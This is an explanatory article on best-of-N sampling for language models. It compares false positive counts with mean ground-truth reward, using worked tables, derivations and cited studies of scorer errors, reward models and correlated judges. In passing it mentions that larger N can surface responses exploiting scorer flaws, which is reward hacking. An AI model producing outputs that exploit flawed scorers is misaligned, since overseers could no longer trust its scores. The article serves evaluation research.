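# False positive counts and mean reward as measures of best-of-N selection

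## Best-of-N selection and two ways to score it

Best-of-N selection, also called best-of-N sampling, is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N responses to one prompt, an automatic scorer rates each one, and the system returns the response with the highest rating. The method is appealing largely because it works with almost any model.

One can judge the results of best-of-N selection by averaging the true quality of the returned responses or by counting the bad responses that the scorer rated as good. The count does not always fall when the average rises. Rho and Lee (2025) plotted both measures against N in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, and both rose as N increased.

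### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a news article, and N is 4. The model writes four summaries, which differ because each is a separate random draw. The scorer gives them 1.3, −0.2, 2.1 and 0.4, and the system returns the third.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) states the same procedure formally. For a prompt x, the model independently samples responses y₁, …, y_N. The scorer computes r(x, yᵢ) for each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected score of the selected response but requires more computation. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better summary, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if the scorer has flaws, a larger N may also make it easier to find responses that exploit them.

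Iyengar (2026) lists several kinds of scorer in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*: unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output), majority votes among the responses, language models acting as judges, and reward models. A reward model is a network, usually trained on human preferences, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. All of these scorers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and their mistakes tend to repeat. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

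Voting can fail even when most responses are valid. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with four valid answers, each of which the model produces 15% of the time, and one invalid answer that it produces 40% of the time. A single draw is valid with probability 0.6, but with enough draws the invalid answer wins the vote.

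### The ground truth and the two thresholds

To judge how good a selected response really was, an evaluator needs a standard independent of the scorer, called the ground truth. It might be a human rating, a known answer or a stricter set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses stricter tests. Its scorers are the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and its ground truth is a much larger set of hidden tests for the same tasks. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted every number to an integer. The function passed the ordinary tests, which contained only integers, but failed the hidden tests, which included decimals. If the same tests had served as both scorer and ground truth, the evaluator would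 have missed the error.

A response is acceptable if it meets a minimum standard on the ground truth. The scorer has its own threshold, the pass mark, above which a response counts as good enough. The two are easy to confuse because experimenters often set both at zero, but they are on different scales, which differ by the scorer's errors. The minimum standard can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rho and Lee observe that people tolerate small faults in creative writing that they would not tolerate in the answer to a factual question.

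Plain best-of-N uses neither threshold. It ranks the candidates and returns the top one, even if all of them are bad. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this ranking from verification, where the scorer accepts or rejects each response independently. Applying a pass mark to the top candidate adds a verification step.

### Four outcomes and five measures

Every selected response either clears the pass mark or doesn't, and is either acceptable or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers here are for an invented run over 100 prompts, with one selected response per prompt.

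| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the pass mark | true positive: 72 | false positive: 12 |
| Falls below it | false negative: 8 | true negative: 8 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive count | the false positives themselves | 12 |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all unacceptable responses | 12/20 = 60% |
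| Precision | true positives ÷ all passed responses | 72/84 = 86% |
| Recall | true positives ÷ all acceptable responses | 72/80 = 90% |
| Answer rate | passed responses ÷ all prompts | 84/100 = 84% |

These measures have different denominators, so they can respond differently to the same change. Suppose the developers switch to a better language model and only 14 of the 100 selected responses are unacceptable, of which 12 still pass. The false positive count stays at 12 per 100 prompts, but the false positive rate rises from 60% to 86% because the scorer was already rejecting the unacceptable responses that disappeared. If the scorer passes 77 of the 86 acceptable responses, precision rises by about one percentage point. Someone reading only the false positive rate would wrongly conclude that the system had become much less safe.

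Rho and Lee describe the false positive rate as an "escape rate", or how often misaligned responses reach the user. This description is slightly imprecise. In the first run above, 60% of the unacceptable responses escape, but a user has a 12% chance per prompt of getting an unacceptable response.

The same issue explains an apparent conflict between two published findings. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models are more prone to false positives, meaning that a larger share of their programs that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Iyengar, working with HumanEval, MBPP and a third set of coding problems, reports that the scorer's false positive rate rises with the model's capability. Both can be true because Stroebl and colleagues divide by the number of programs that passed, which concerns precision, while Iyengar divides by the number that were wrong. A strong model writes fewer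 wrong programs, but a larger share of those pass the tests.

One can compute a false positive rate over all the candidates the model wrote or only over the selected ones. The two rates will generally differ because selection favours the highest-scoring candidates. From here on, the false positive count covers only the selected responses to a fixed set of prompts. The set needs to be fixed because doubling the number of prompts would roughly double the count.

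Researchers who study abstention, where a system may decline to answer, call the answer rate "coverage". Iyengar and others who study repeated sampling use "coverage" for the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. That probability can be close to 100% even when the system returns mostly wrong answers.

### The average, and what it leaves out

Mean ground-truth reward is the average true quality of the selected responses over all prompts. It uses no pass mark. It differs from the average of the scorer's own ratings, which tends to be too high. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used reward models to pick the best of several responses, then rated the picks with other reward models trained on the same task. The model that had done the picking gave them higher ratings than the others did.

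Even with a perfect ground truth, very different systems can have the same average score. For example, suppose two systems each answer 100 prompts, and the quality of each answer is scored from −1 to 1, with anything below zero unacceptable.

| | True quality of responses | Mean | Unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.4 on all 100 prompts | 0.40 | 0 |
| System B | 0.7 on 80 prompts, −0.8 on 20 | 0.40 | 20 |

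System B gains 56 points from its good responses and loses 16 from its bad ones, for a total of 40 points over 100 prompts, the same as System A. If its good responses scored 0.8 each and nothing else changed, System B would have a higher average than System A but would still give one user in five a bad response.

This matters more when a failure would do more harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep their safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine once averaged. For a tool that suggests blog post titles, though, the mean may be most of what anyone needs to know.

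A count of unacceptable responses also doesn't reflect some differences in quality. Responses with rewards of −0.01 and −0.8 each add one to the count, and it doesn't change when already acceptable responses improve. If System A's reward rose from 0.4 to 0.9 on every prompt, its count would stay at zero.

### The gate

The number of unacceptable responses and the number of false positives are different measures. Which one describes the user's experience depends on what the system does when the selected response has a low score. A gate is a rule that withholds the selected response if it scores below the pass mark. The system might then return nothing or, in an example from Rho and Lee, pass a customer's question to a human agent.

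Suppose the scorer passes all 80 of System B's good responses and 5 of its 20 bad ones, so the false positive count is 5. With a gate, those 5 bad responses reach users and the system withholds the other 15. Without a gate, all 20 reach users, including the 15 that the scorer correctly marked as poor. Plain best-of-N has no gate, so the false positive count covers only some of its failures, the bad responses that the scorer passed. Measuring how often users receive a bad response requires counting all 20.

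When a gate withholds some responses, the mean reward also depends on how those responses are counted. System B's mean is still 0.40 over all selected responses, including the withheld ones, but it is 0.52 if withheld responses count as zero and 0.61 if the average covers only the 85 prompts that received an answer. Stroebl and colleagues give zero reward when nothing passes, while Iyengar, who measures the share of tasks solved, treats an abstention as a failure. Results from different papers can be safely compared only when the papers use the same convention.

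A gate that withholds every answer has no false positives but is useless. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore reports the answer rate alongside the share of given answers that are wrong (one minus precision), which is undefined for a system that never answers. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), accuracy on the answered questions alone is insufficient because it omits the answers lost to abstention. A low false positive count also needs to be reported with the answer rate.

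### Why many scorers have no natural pass mark

All of this assumes that the scorer has a sensible pass mark. Many reward models don't come with one because developers usually train them on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The data record only which response the person picked, even if the person thought both were terrible.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ at

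σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%, and so do scores of −5 and −6, because the difference is 1 in both cases and the formula uses only the difference. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, so no amount of comparison data can determine the constant. The constant can even be different for each prompt, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the general result that reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone.

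This does not affect best-of-N selection. Subtracting 3 from the scores of the four summaries gives −1.7, −3.2, −0.9 and −2.6, and the third is still selected. But with a pass mark of zero, the third summary now fails instead of passing, although neither the summary nor the ranking has changed. Benchmarks that test whether a reward model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt cannot detect such a shift.

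In practice, the scores are less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, which amounts to applying one pass mark to all of them. It then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score. The subtraction should have done no harm if score levels were meaningless from one prompt to the next. But for the three reward models trained on pairwise preferences, it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by between 0.15 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so those models had evidently learned something about absolute quality. Pairwise training does not guarantee this, however, and nothing makes zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

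One common adjustment to reward model training can make a score of zero misleading. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), the summed scores of the preferred and rejected responses. This centres each pair's scores near zero and makes scores from different reward models easier to combine. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for the company's training library, describes the penalty as an option that is off by default. With the penalty on, zero marks roughly the middle of the pair that the person saw, even if both responses were dreadful or both were excellent.

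For a score of zero to mean "acceptable", the training data must include judgements of acceptability. Ratings of single responses can supply these, but Rho and Lee instead keep the comparisons and let the person reject every response on offer. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so the probability of choosing response i is e^(Rᵢ) divided by 1 plus the sum of e^(Rⱼ) over all the responses, where the 1 is the term for rejection. Adding a constant to every response's score now changes the predictions, because the rejection score stays at zero. A person offered a single response with a score of zero would accept it half the time, and Rho and Lee set their pass mark at that score.

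## Theory: why correct answers and false positives can rise together

The simplest scorer to analyse only accepts or rejects a response. Unit tests work this way, and so does a reward model used only to check whether a response clears the pass mark. Three probabilities then describe a prompt. The model writes a correct response with probability p, and the scorer accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. So t is recall and f is the false positive rate, both taken over everything the model might write for that prompt, not just the selected responses. "Correct" means the same as "acceptable" here, since most of this theory comes from work on math and code.

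### One prompt

Each draw has three possible results. With probability tp, the response is correct and the scorer accepts it. With probability f(1 − p), the response is wrong and the scorer accepts it anyway. Otherwise the scorer rejects the response. The total probability of acceptance is

s = tp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the system goes through the N responses in order and returns the first one that the scorer accepts. It returns the third response, and that response is correct, if the scorer rejects the first two (probability (1 − s)²) and the third is both correct and accepted (probability tp). Adding up the same product for all N positions gives a geometric series:

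tp + (1 − s)tp + (1 − s)²tp + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)tp = (tp/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

In October 2026, Iyengar derived the same formula for the chance of returning a correct answer, but for a different selector, which examines all N responses and picks one at random from those the scorer accepted. The proof gives every response a random arrival time, so picking at random among the accepted responses is equivalent to picking the first of them to arrive.

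The counterpart for false positives follows by putting f(1 − p) in place of tp:

(f(1 − p)/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The two expressions add up to 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that at least one response passes. Both are proportional to that chance, so they grow with N in the fixed ratio tp to f(1 − p), and precision stays at tp/s. For a hard prompt with p = 0.02, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, one draw has a 1.8% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 9.8% chance of producing a false positive. With 32 draws, the chances rise to 15.2% and 82.8%. Both are about eight and a half times larger, but the precision is still 15.5%, so an answer that passes is no more likely to be correct.

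A system can also keep drawing until an answer passes. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this method's accuracy on a prompt equals the scorer's precision on that prompt, and that it needs 1/s draws on average. On the hard prompt, it needs an average of 8.6 draws, and the answer it returns is wrong 84% of the time.

### The precision ceiling

As N grows, (1 − s)^N approaches zero and the chance of returning a correct answer approaches tp/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. For the hard prompt the ceiling is 15.5%, yet there is a 48% chance that at least one of 32 responses is correct. If the scorer never accepted a wrong response (f = 0), the system would return a correct one 44% of the time at N = 32. False positives therefore displace correct answers that the model has already written, as well as being returned for prompts that would otherwise go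 unanswered.

A small pilot can fail to reveal the ceiling. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N times the average value of f. With f = 0.001 and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the scorer looks flawless. But on a hard prompt where p is also 0.001, the ceiling with t = 0.9 is only 47%, and it will limit a system that draws tens of thousands of responses.

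Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, their work on reward models that score individual steps of a solution. They conclude that if the scorer accepts some wrong responses, success stays below 100% however large N becomes, even when it accepts every correct one. Success still approaches 100% if the scorer rejects some correct responses but accepts no wrong ones, though it takes more draws.

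That is right for scorers that make only one kind of error, but most make both, and then rejecting correct responses also lowers the ceiling. Halving t from 0.9 to 0.45 on the hard prompt, with f fixed at 0.1, cuts the ceiling from 15.5% to 8.4%. For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of f to t. A stricter pass mark usually reduces both t and f, and it raises the ceiling only if f falls by a larger factor than t.

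It is hard to tell in advance whether a stricter mark will do so. Dorner and colleagues studied systems that use more computation by raising the pass mark and drawing responses until one clears it. They proved that accuracy at small budgets does not determine accuracy at large ones. Any results observed up to some budget are consistent with one scorer that would go on to reach 100% accuracy and another that would fall to zero. If each rise in the mark rejects wrong responses efficiently enough to meet the theory's usual regularity condition (a concave curve of t against f), accuracy cannot fall to zero, but the outcome could still be anything from no further improvement to 100% accuracy.

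The ceiling also limits how far extra draws can make up for a weaker model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's accuracy on a single draw exceeds a weak model's precision after checking, resampling can't raise the weak model's accuracy to the strong model's, however many draws are used. On the hard prompt above, a model that is right 20% of the time without a scorer is more accurate than the weaker model at every N.

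### A mix of easy and hard prompts

Precision on each prompt stays constant, but precision over a whole set of prompts can fall a long way. Consider 100 prompts, of which 80 are easy (p = 0.8) and 20 are hard (p = 0.02). The scorer has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on all of them. On an easy prompt it accepts a response with probability 0.74, and 97% of what it accepts is correct. On a hard prompt it accepts a response with probability 0.116, and 16% of what it accepts is correct. The formulas give these expected results:

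| N | Correct answers that pass | False positives | Precision | Prompts where nothing passes | Wrong outputs without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 3.6 | 94% | 38.5 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 5.7 | 93% | 21.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 8.7 | 90% | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 12.8 | 86% | 7.5 | 20.2 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 16.7 | 83% | 2.8 | 19.5 |
| 32 | 80.9 | 18.7 | 81% | 0.4 | 19.1 |

Correct answers and false positives both rise with N, but at different stages. By N = 4, the system has an answer for nearly every easy prompt, so the number of correct answers levels off. As N grows further, more of the hard prompts get an answer that passes, but five in six of those answers are wrong. Between N = 4 and N = 32, the system gains about two correct answers and ten false positives.

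The scorer does not get worse as N grows. Overall precision falls because answers to hard prompts make up a larger share of the passed answers, rising from 2.3 of 61.5 at N = 1 to 19.6 of 99.6 at N = 32. Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives became more common with more attempts, even though the attempts were independent. They traced this to the difficulty of the programming tasks, which fell into two clusters. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

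Difficulty varies just as widely in mathematics. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would be expected to produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The same effect appears when developers use best-of-N selection to collect training data, keeping a response that passed as a good example and one that failed as a bad example. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that on one problem the share of passed answers that are false doesn't depend on N. But a larger N adds problems for which a smaller N would have found no passing answer. A problem added only at the Nth attempt has an observed pass rate of 1/N, so its p is probably low and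 its share of false positives high.

Rao and colleagues estimate p from that observed rate, assuming that the scorer accepts every correct answer. With f = 0.1, their formula puts the false share among newly added problems at 11% for N = 2, 33% for N = 4 and 78% for N = 8. From N = 10 onwards it gives 100%, because the scorer's errors alone would produce one pass in ten, so the estimate of p drops to zero. This overstates the false share, since ten attempts cannot establish that a model will never solve a problem. They acknowledge that this kind of estimate ignores the uncertainty of small samples, and add a Bayesian version that starts from a range of possible values for p.

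### What the gate changes

The last column of the table falls as the false positive count rises. It counts all wrong outputs, because without a gate the rejected responses reach users too. Of the 100 outputs, 35.6 are wrong at N = 1 and 19.1 at N = 32. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, mean ground-truth reward rises from 0.64 to 0.81 while the false positive count grows fivefold. N = 32 is therefore better for a user who sees every output but not the scorer's verdict.

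The scorer's verdict does matter to a user who sees it. At N = 1, the scorer rejects 32 of the 35.6 wrong outputs, which gives the user a useful warning. At N = 32, it approves nearly all the wrong outputs.

Agrawal and colleagues get the ungated figures by adding a term for the case where no response passes. This happens with probability (1 − s)^N, and the system then falls back on a rejected response, which is correct with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − s). They drop the term because it shrinks quickly as N grows. That is reasonable for easy prompts, but for the hard prompts in the example, there is still a 37% chance that no response passes at N = 8.

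The choice of fallback can also matter. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure in which the model writes N + 1 responses, the scorer inspects N of them, and the system returns any one of the N + 1 if none passes. On an easy prompt, a rejected response is correct 31% of the time and the uninspected one is correct 80% of the time, so returning the uninspected response would be better.

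With a gate, whether N = 1 or N = 32 is better depends on the penalty for a false positive. If a correct answer scores 1, a withheld answer 0 and a false positive −c, N = 1 is better once c exceeds about 1.5, because going from N = 1 to N = 32 adds 22.9 correct answers and 15.2 false positives.

Neither extreme is the best choice at that point, however. With c = 1.5, N = 1 and N = 32 are each worth about 53 points, while N = 3 is worth 66. An intermediate N does well only because the system must use the same N for every prompt. On any single prompt, the expected value is

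((1 − (1 − s)^N)/s) × (tp − c·f(1 − p)),

and N has no effect on the sign of the second factor. An easy prompt is worth answering unless a false positive costs more than 36 correct answers, and each extra draw helps. A hard prompt is not worth answering once a false positive costs more than 0.18 of a correct answer, and each extra draw hurts. A system that could recognise hard prompts would decline them and draw freely on the rest. Stroebl and colleagues put the same kind of cost on false positives in code and also found that small values of N were best.

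Iyengar treats an abstention as a failure, which amounts to setting c to zero. In this model, the share of prompts solved can then only rise with N, and the growing number of false positives doesn't affect it.

### Rho and Lee's argument for hard prompts

Rho and Lee reach a similar conclusion about false positives by a different argument, for a system that selects the highest-scoring answer. They define a hard prompt as one where p is very small and argue that the probability of a false positive on such a prompt, P(N), rises with N.

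They begin by splitting the problem according to how many of the N responses are good. Let q_N(k) be the probability that exactly k are good, which follows the binomial distribution, and let A(k, N) be the probability of a false positive in that case. Then

P(N) = Σ A(k, N) q_N(k),

where the sum runs over k from 0 to N.

Next they keep k fixed and add one more bad response. If the winner was already a false positive, the new response either scores lower and changes nothing, or scores higher and wins as a false positive itself. If the winner was good or fell below the pass mark, the new response may turn the outcome into a false positive. Adding a bad response therefore never removes a false positive, so A(k, N + 1) is at least as large as A(k, N). This step is a proof and holds for any p.

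In practice the extra response may be good or bad. The standard recurrence for the binomial distribution covers both possibilities: q_(N+1)(k) = (1 − p)q_N(k) + p·q_N(k − 1). Substituting it into the sum gives

P(N + 1) − P(N) = Σ q_N(k)[A(k, N + 1) − A(k, N)] − p Σ A(k, N + 1)[q_N(k) − q_N(k − 1)].

This equation is also exact. The first sum cannot be negative, because of the previous step. In the second sum, the bracket is positive when k is below (N + 1)p and negative when k is above it. If (N + 1)p is less than 1, only the k = 0 term lowers the difference, and it is multiplied by the small factor p. Rho and Lee call the negative contributions negligible and conclude that P(N) rises.

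That last step is an approximation, and it can fail because the first sum may be just as small. Suppose all the responses so far are bad and each clears the pass mark with probability f. The chance that at least one clears it is 1 − (1 − f)^N, and another bad response raises this by f(1 − f)^N. With f = 0.1, the increase is 0.09 at N = 1 but only 0.003 at N = 32, well below a p of 0.02. The argument works for any given N if f is strictly between 0 and 1 and p is small enough, but it does not cover very large N for a fixed p. Rho and Lee limit the claim to cases where N is not large enough.

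The same difference is easier to interpret when the terms are grouped by what the new response turns out to be:

P(N + 1) − P(N) = (1 − p) Σ q_N(k)[A(k, N + 1) − A(k, N)] − p Σ q_N(k)[A(k, N) − A(k + 1, N + 1)].

The new response is bad with probability 1 − p, in which case it may create a false positive, and good with probability p, in which case it may remove one by outscoring it. Whether the total number of false positives rises depends on how often good responses outscore false positives.

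When a scorer only accepts or rejects, a good response cannot outscore a bad one that also passed. The formula from the start of this section then applies, and the probability of a false positive rises with N on every prompt where p is below 1 and f is above 0. The size of the rise varies. In the example, increasing N from 1 to 32 raises the probability from 2.0% to 2.7% on an easy prompt and from 9.8% to 82.8% on a hard one.

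With finer scores, the false positive rate can rise and then fall as N grows. This happens if a scorer always ranks good responses above bad ones but has a pass mark so low that one bad response in ten clears it (f = 0.1). A false positive then occurs when all N responses are bad and at least one passes, which has probability (1 − p)^N(1 − (1 − f)^N). If 2% of responses are good (p = 0.02), this probability is 9.8% at N = 1, peaks at 59% around N = 17, and falls to 51% at N = 32 and 7.5% at N = 128. Real scorers rank less reliably, and their false positive rate at large N depends on which responses get the highest scores.

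### When the scorer repeats its mistakes

The accept/reject formulas assume that the draws are independent given the prompt. This is reasonable when the model writes each response separately and the scorer judges each one on its own, but less so when a system revises earlier responses or steers the model away from them. Iyengar also notes that the formula doesn't model duplicated and near-duplicated answers, which may bias its predictions at large N.

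Even with independence given the prompt, the scorer can make the same mistake repeatedly. If it always accepts a particular wrong answer, f is high on the prompts where the model tends to give that answer. The 80/20 example instead used f = 0.1 for every prompt, and its results depend heavily on that choice.

Suppose instead that the scorer accepts every wrong answer on 2 of the 20 hard prompts and none on the other 18. The average f on hard prompts is still 0.1, and the results at N = 1 are the same as before, with 3.6 false positives and 58 correct answers. But at N = 32 there are 4.1 false positives instead of 18.7, and 85.8 correct answers instead of 80.9. Precision rises slightly, from 94% at N = 1 to 95% at N = 32. The first draw on the two bad prompts nearly always produces a false positive, so further draws add almost no more. On the other 18 hard prompts, extra draws can only find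 correct answers.

An evaluator who knows only the average false positive rate therefore can't tell whether the count will multiply or barely change. Some real scorers resemble the second version more than the first. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar used each problem's public tests as the scorer and found that they accepted no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Stroebl and colleagues likewise attribute most of the false positives in their data to a subset of tasks with poor tests. Rao and colleagues assume a constant f in their derivation but acknowledge that it varies with the problem, just as a random guess succeeds more often on a multiple-choice question than on an open one.

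Repeated mistakes also matter when a system runs the scorer several times on the same response. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls repeated sampling of different answers a search policy and distinguishes it from making the check itself more reliable. Checking one response several times can change t and f, while drawing more responses changes neither.

If the checks were independent, the improvement would be dramatic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for a system that accepts a response only when all k checks pass it. Precision becomes

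pt^k / (pt^k + (1 − p)f^k).

On the hard prompt, three independent checks would raise precision from 16% to 94%. The system would also accept far fewer responses, needing about 64 draws on average to find one it accepts, up from 8.6. But according to the paper, running the checks with different random seeds does not make them independent. Some responses are harder to judge than others, and a systematic error will recur on every run.

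Using different judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language-model judges. If their errors had been independent, the majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Differences in item difficulty accounted for just 7% of the shortfall, so the judges shared many mistakes that difficulty doesn't explain.

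*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent judges that such a panel is equivalent to. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, that number is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

Extra checks can even lower precision. Iyengar models this by giving each response its own probability of passing a check and taking a majority vote over k checks. With many checks, a response that has a 75% chance of passing each one will almost always pass the vote, and a response with a 5% chance will almost always fail it. If every response either always passes or always fails, repeating the check changes nothing.

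One of Iyengar's examples has p = 0.4. Of the wrong responses, 60% pass a single check with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05, so a single check accepts 47% of wrong responses and a vote over very many checks accepts 60%. Of the correct responses, 90% always pass and 10% never do, so voting leaves their acceptance rate at 90%. Voting therefore lowers the precision ceiling from 56% to 50%. In general, voting lowers the ceiling when it increases the acceptance of wrong responses by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

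With real judges, extra checks can lower or raise the ceiling. Iyengar took verdicts from eight language-model judges, treated each check as a call to a randomly chosen judge, and compared one check with a majority of nine. On the MATH-500 problems, nine checks raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose by a larger factor for wrong answers, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average barely moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. The share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points at N = 4 and by 4.8 at N = 64.

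Iyengar also forecast the GPQA gains from acceptance rates averaged across questions. The forecasts were 3.7 points at N = 4 and 10.0 at N = 64, at least twice the real gains, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. Forecasts that kept each question's responses and judge verdicts together came within 0.2 points of the real gains.

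## Theory: how the highest scores decide both measures

The accept/reject model treats all passing responses alike. With finer scores, both measures depend mainly on the quality of the responses at the top of the scorer's ranking.

### Score ranks

A response's score rank, u, is the share of the model's possible responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model might write. If no two responses tie, a single random draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1.

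The best of N draws has a rank of at most u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the best draw's rank, N·u^(N−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows in a short proof. The density is flat at N = 1 and concentrates near 1 as N grows. The best draw's average rank is N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.8 for four and 0.97 for 32. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* uses this formula as its theoretical curve for best-of-N. At N = 64, the best draw comes from the top 1% of ranks about half the time.

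### Two integrals with the same weight

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u. A response at rank u wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. So

mean reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues build their theory in *Whether or Where?* (2026) on this identity. They credit the approach to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, who also replaced scores with uniform ranks in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The curve Q depends on the model and the scorer but not on N, so drawing more responses only shifts the weight towards the top of the curve.

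False positives have a matching formula. Let b(u) be the chance that a response at rank u is unacceptable, and let m be the rank of the pass mark, meaning the share of responses to this prompt that score below it. Then

false positive probability = ∫ₘ¹ b(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

If the integral starts at 0 instead of m, it gives the chance that the selected response is unacceptable, whether or not it passes. The expected false positive count over a set of prompts is the sum of their false positive probabilities. b and m vary from prompt to prompt, and m may be close to 1 on a hard prompt.

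If b is constant above the pass mark, the integral is b(1 − m^N), which is the accept/reject formula with m = 1 − s.

The weight N·u^(N−1) is the same in both integrals, so any disagreement between the measures comes from what it multiplies. One source is the lower limit m. If rewards are only 1 or 0, the mean rises as fast as the total share of unacceptable winners falls, but the false positive integral leaves out unacceptable winners below the pass mark. As N grows, winners below the mark become rare, and some are replaced by unacceptable responses that pass. The false positive count rises if these outnumber the false positives that acceptable responses replace. Once nearly every winner passes, the count can only fall when the mean rises.

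Mean reward can also rise along with the number of false positives when quality is graded, without a pass mark. Suppose responses at middling ranks all have a true reward of 0.2, while at the top ranks 90% have a reward of 0.9 and 10% have −0.5. Moving from the middle to the top raises Q from 0.2 to 0.76 and b from 0 to 0.1. A larger N then raises the average reward but gives more users an unacceptable response.

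### A rising count from a good scorer

Suppose b(u) = 1 − u, so that the lowest-ranked responses are almost all unacceptable and the highest-ranked are almost all acceptable. Half of the model's responses are acceptable overall, and the pass mark is at the median, m = 0.5. The false positive probability is then

(1 − (N + 2)/2^(N+1))/(N + 1),

and the chance that the winner is unacceptable, whether or not it passes, is 1/(N + 1). Per 100 prompts, the expected results are:

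| N | Acceptable and passes | False positives | Unacceptable, below the mark | All unacceptable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 78% |
| 3 | 70.3 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 80% |
| 4 | 77.5 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 20.0 | 83% |
| 8 | 88.7 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 89% |
| 32 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 97% |

Between N = 1 and N = 3, the false positive count rises from 12.5 to 17.2, but the number of unacceptable outputs halves and precision improves. Someone tracking only the false positive count would stop at N = 1, which is the worst choice for users who see every output. Even with a gate, N = 3 is better than N = 1 unless a false positive does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

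The size of the rise depends on the pass mark. If the mark moves up to rank 0.8 and nothing else changes, the count starts at 2.0 per 100 prompts, triples to 6.3 at N = 8 and then falls to 3.0 at N = 32. The stricter mark gives fewer false positives at every N, but its curve looks more alarming because the count triples. With the mark at or below rank 0.25, the count never rises. The mean is the same in all these cases because it depends only on ranks. The constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined can change the false positive curve in the same way as moving the mark.

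Rho and Lee propose raising the pass mark as N grows. If F(r) is the chance that one response scores at most r, the best of N scores at most r with probability F(r)^N. They choose a new mark τ so that F(τ)^N = F(0), which moves the mark from rank m to rank m^(1/N) and keeps the chance that the winner passes at 1 − m for every N. In the example with m = 0.5, the mark at N = 32 would be at rank 0.979 and the false positive count would fall from 3.0 to 0.5. But the system would withhold half of its answers, and 95% of the withheld answers would be acceptable. The rule makes more sense on hard prompts, which Rho and Lee use to set the mark.

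### How often the curves can turn

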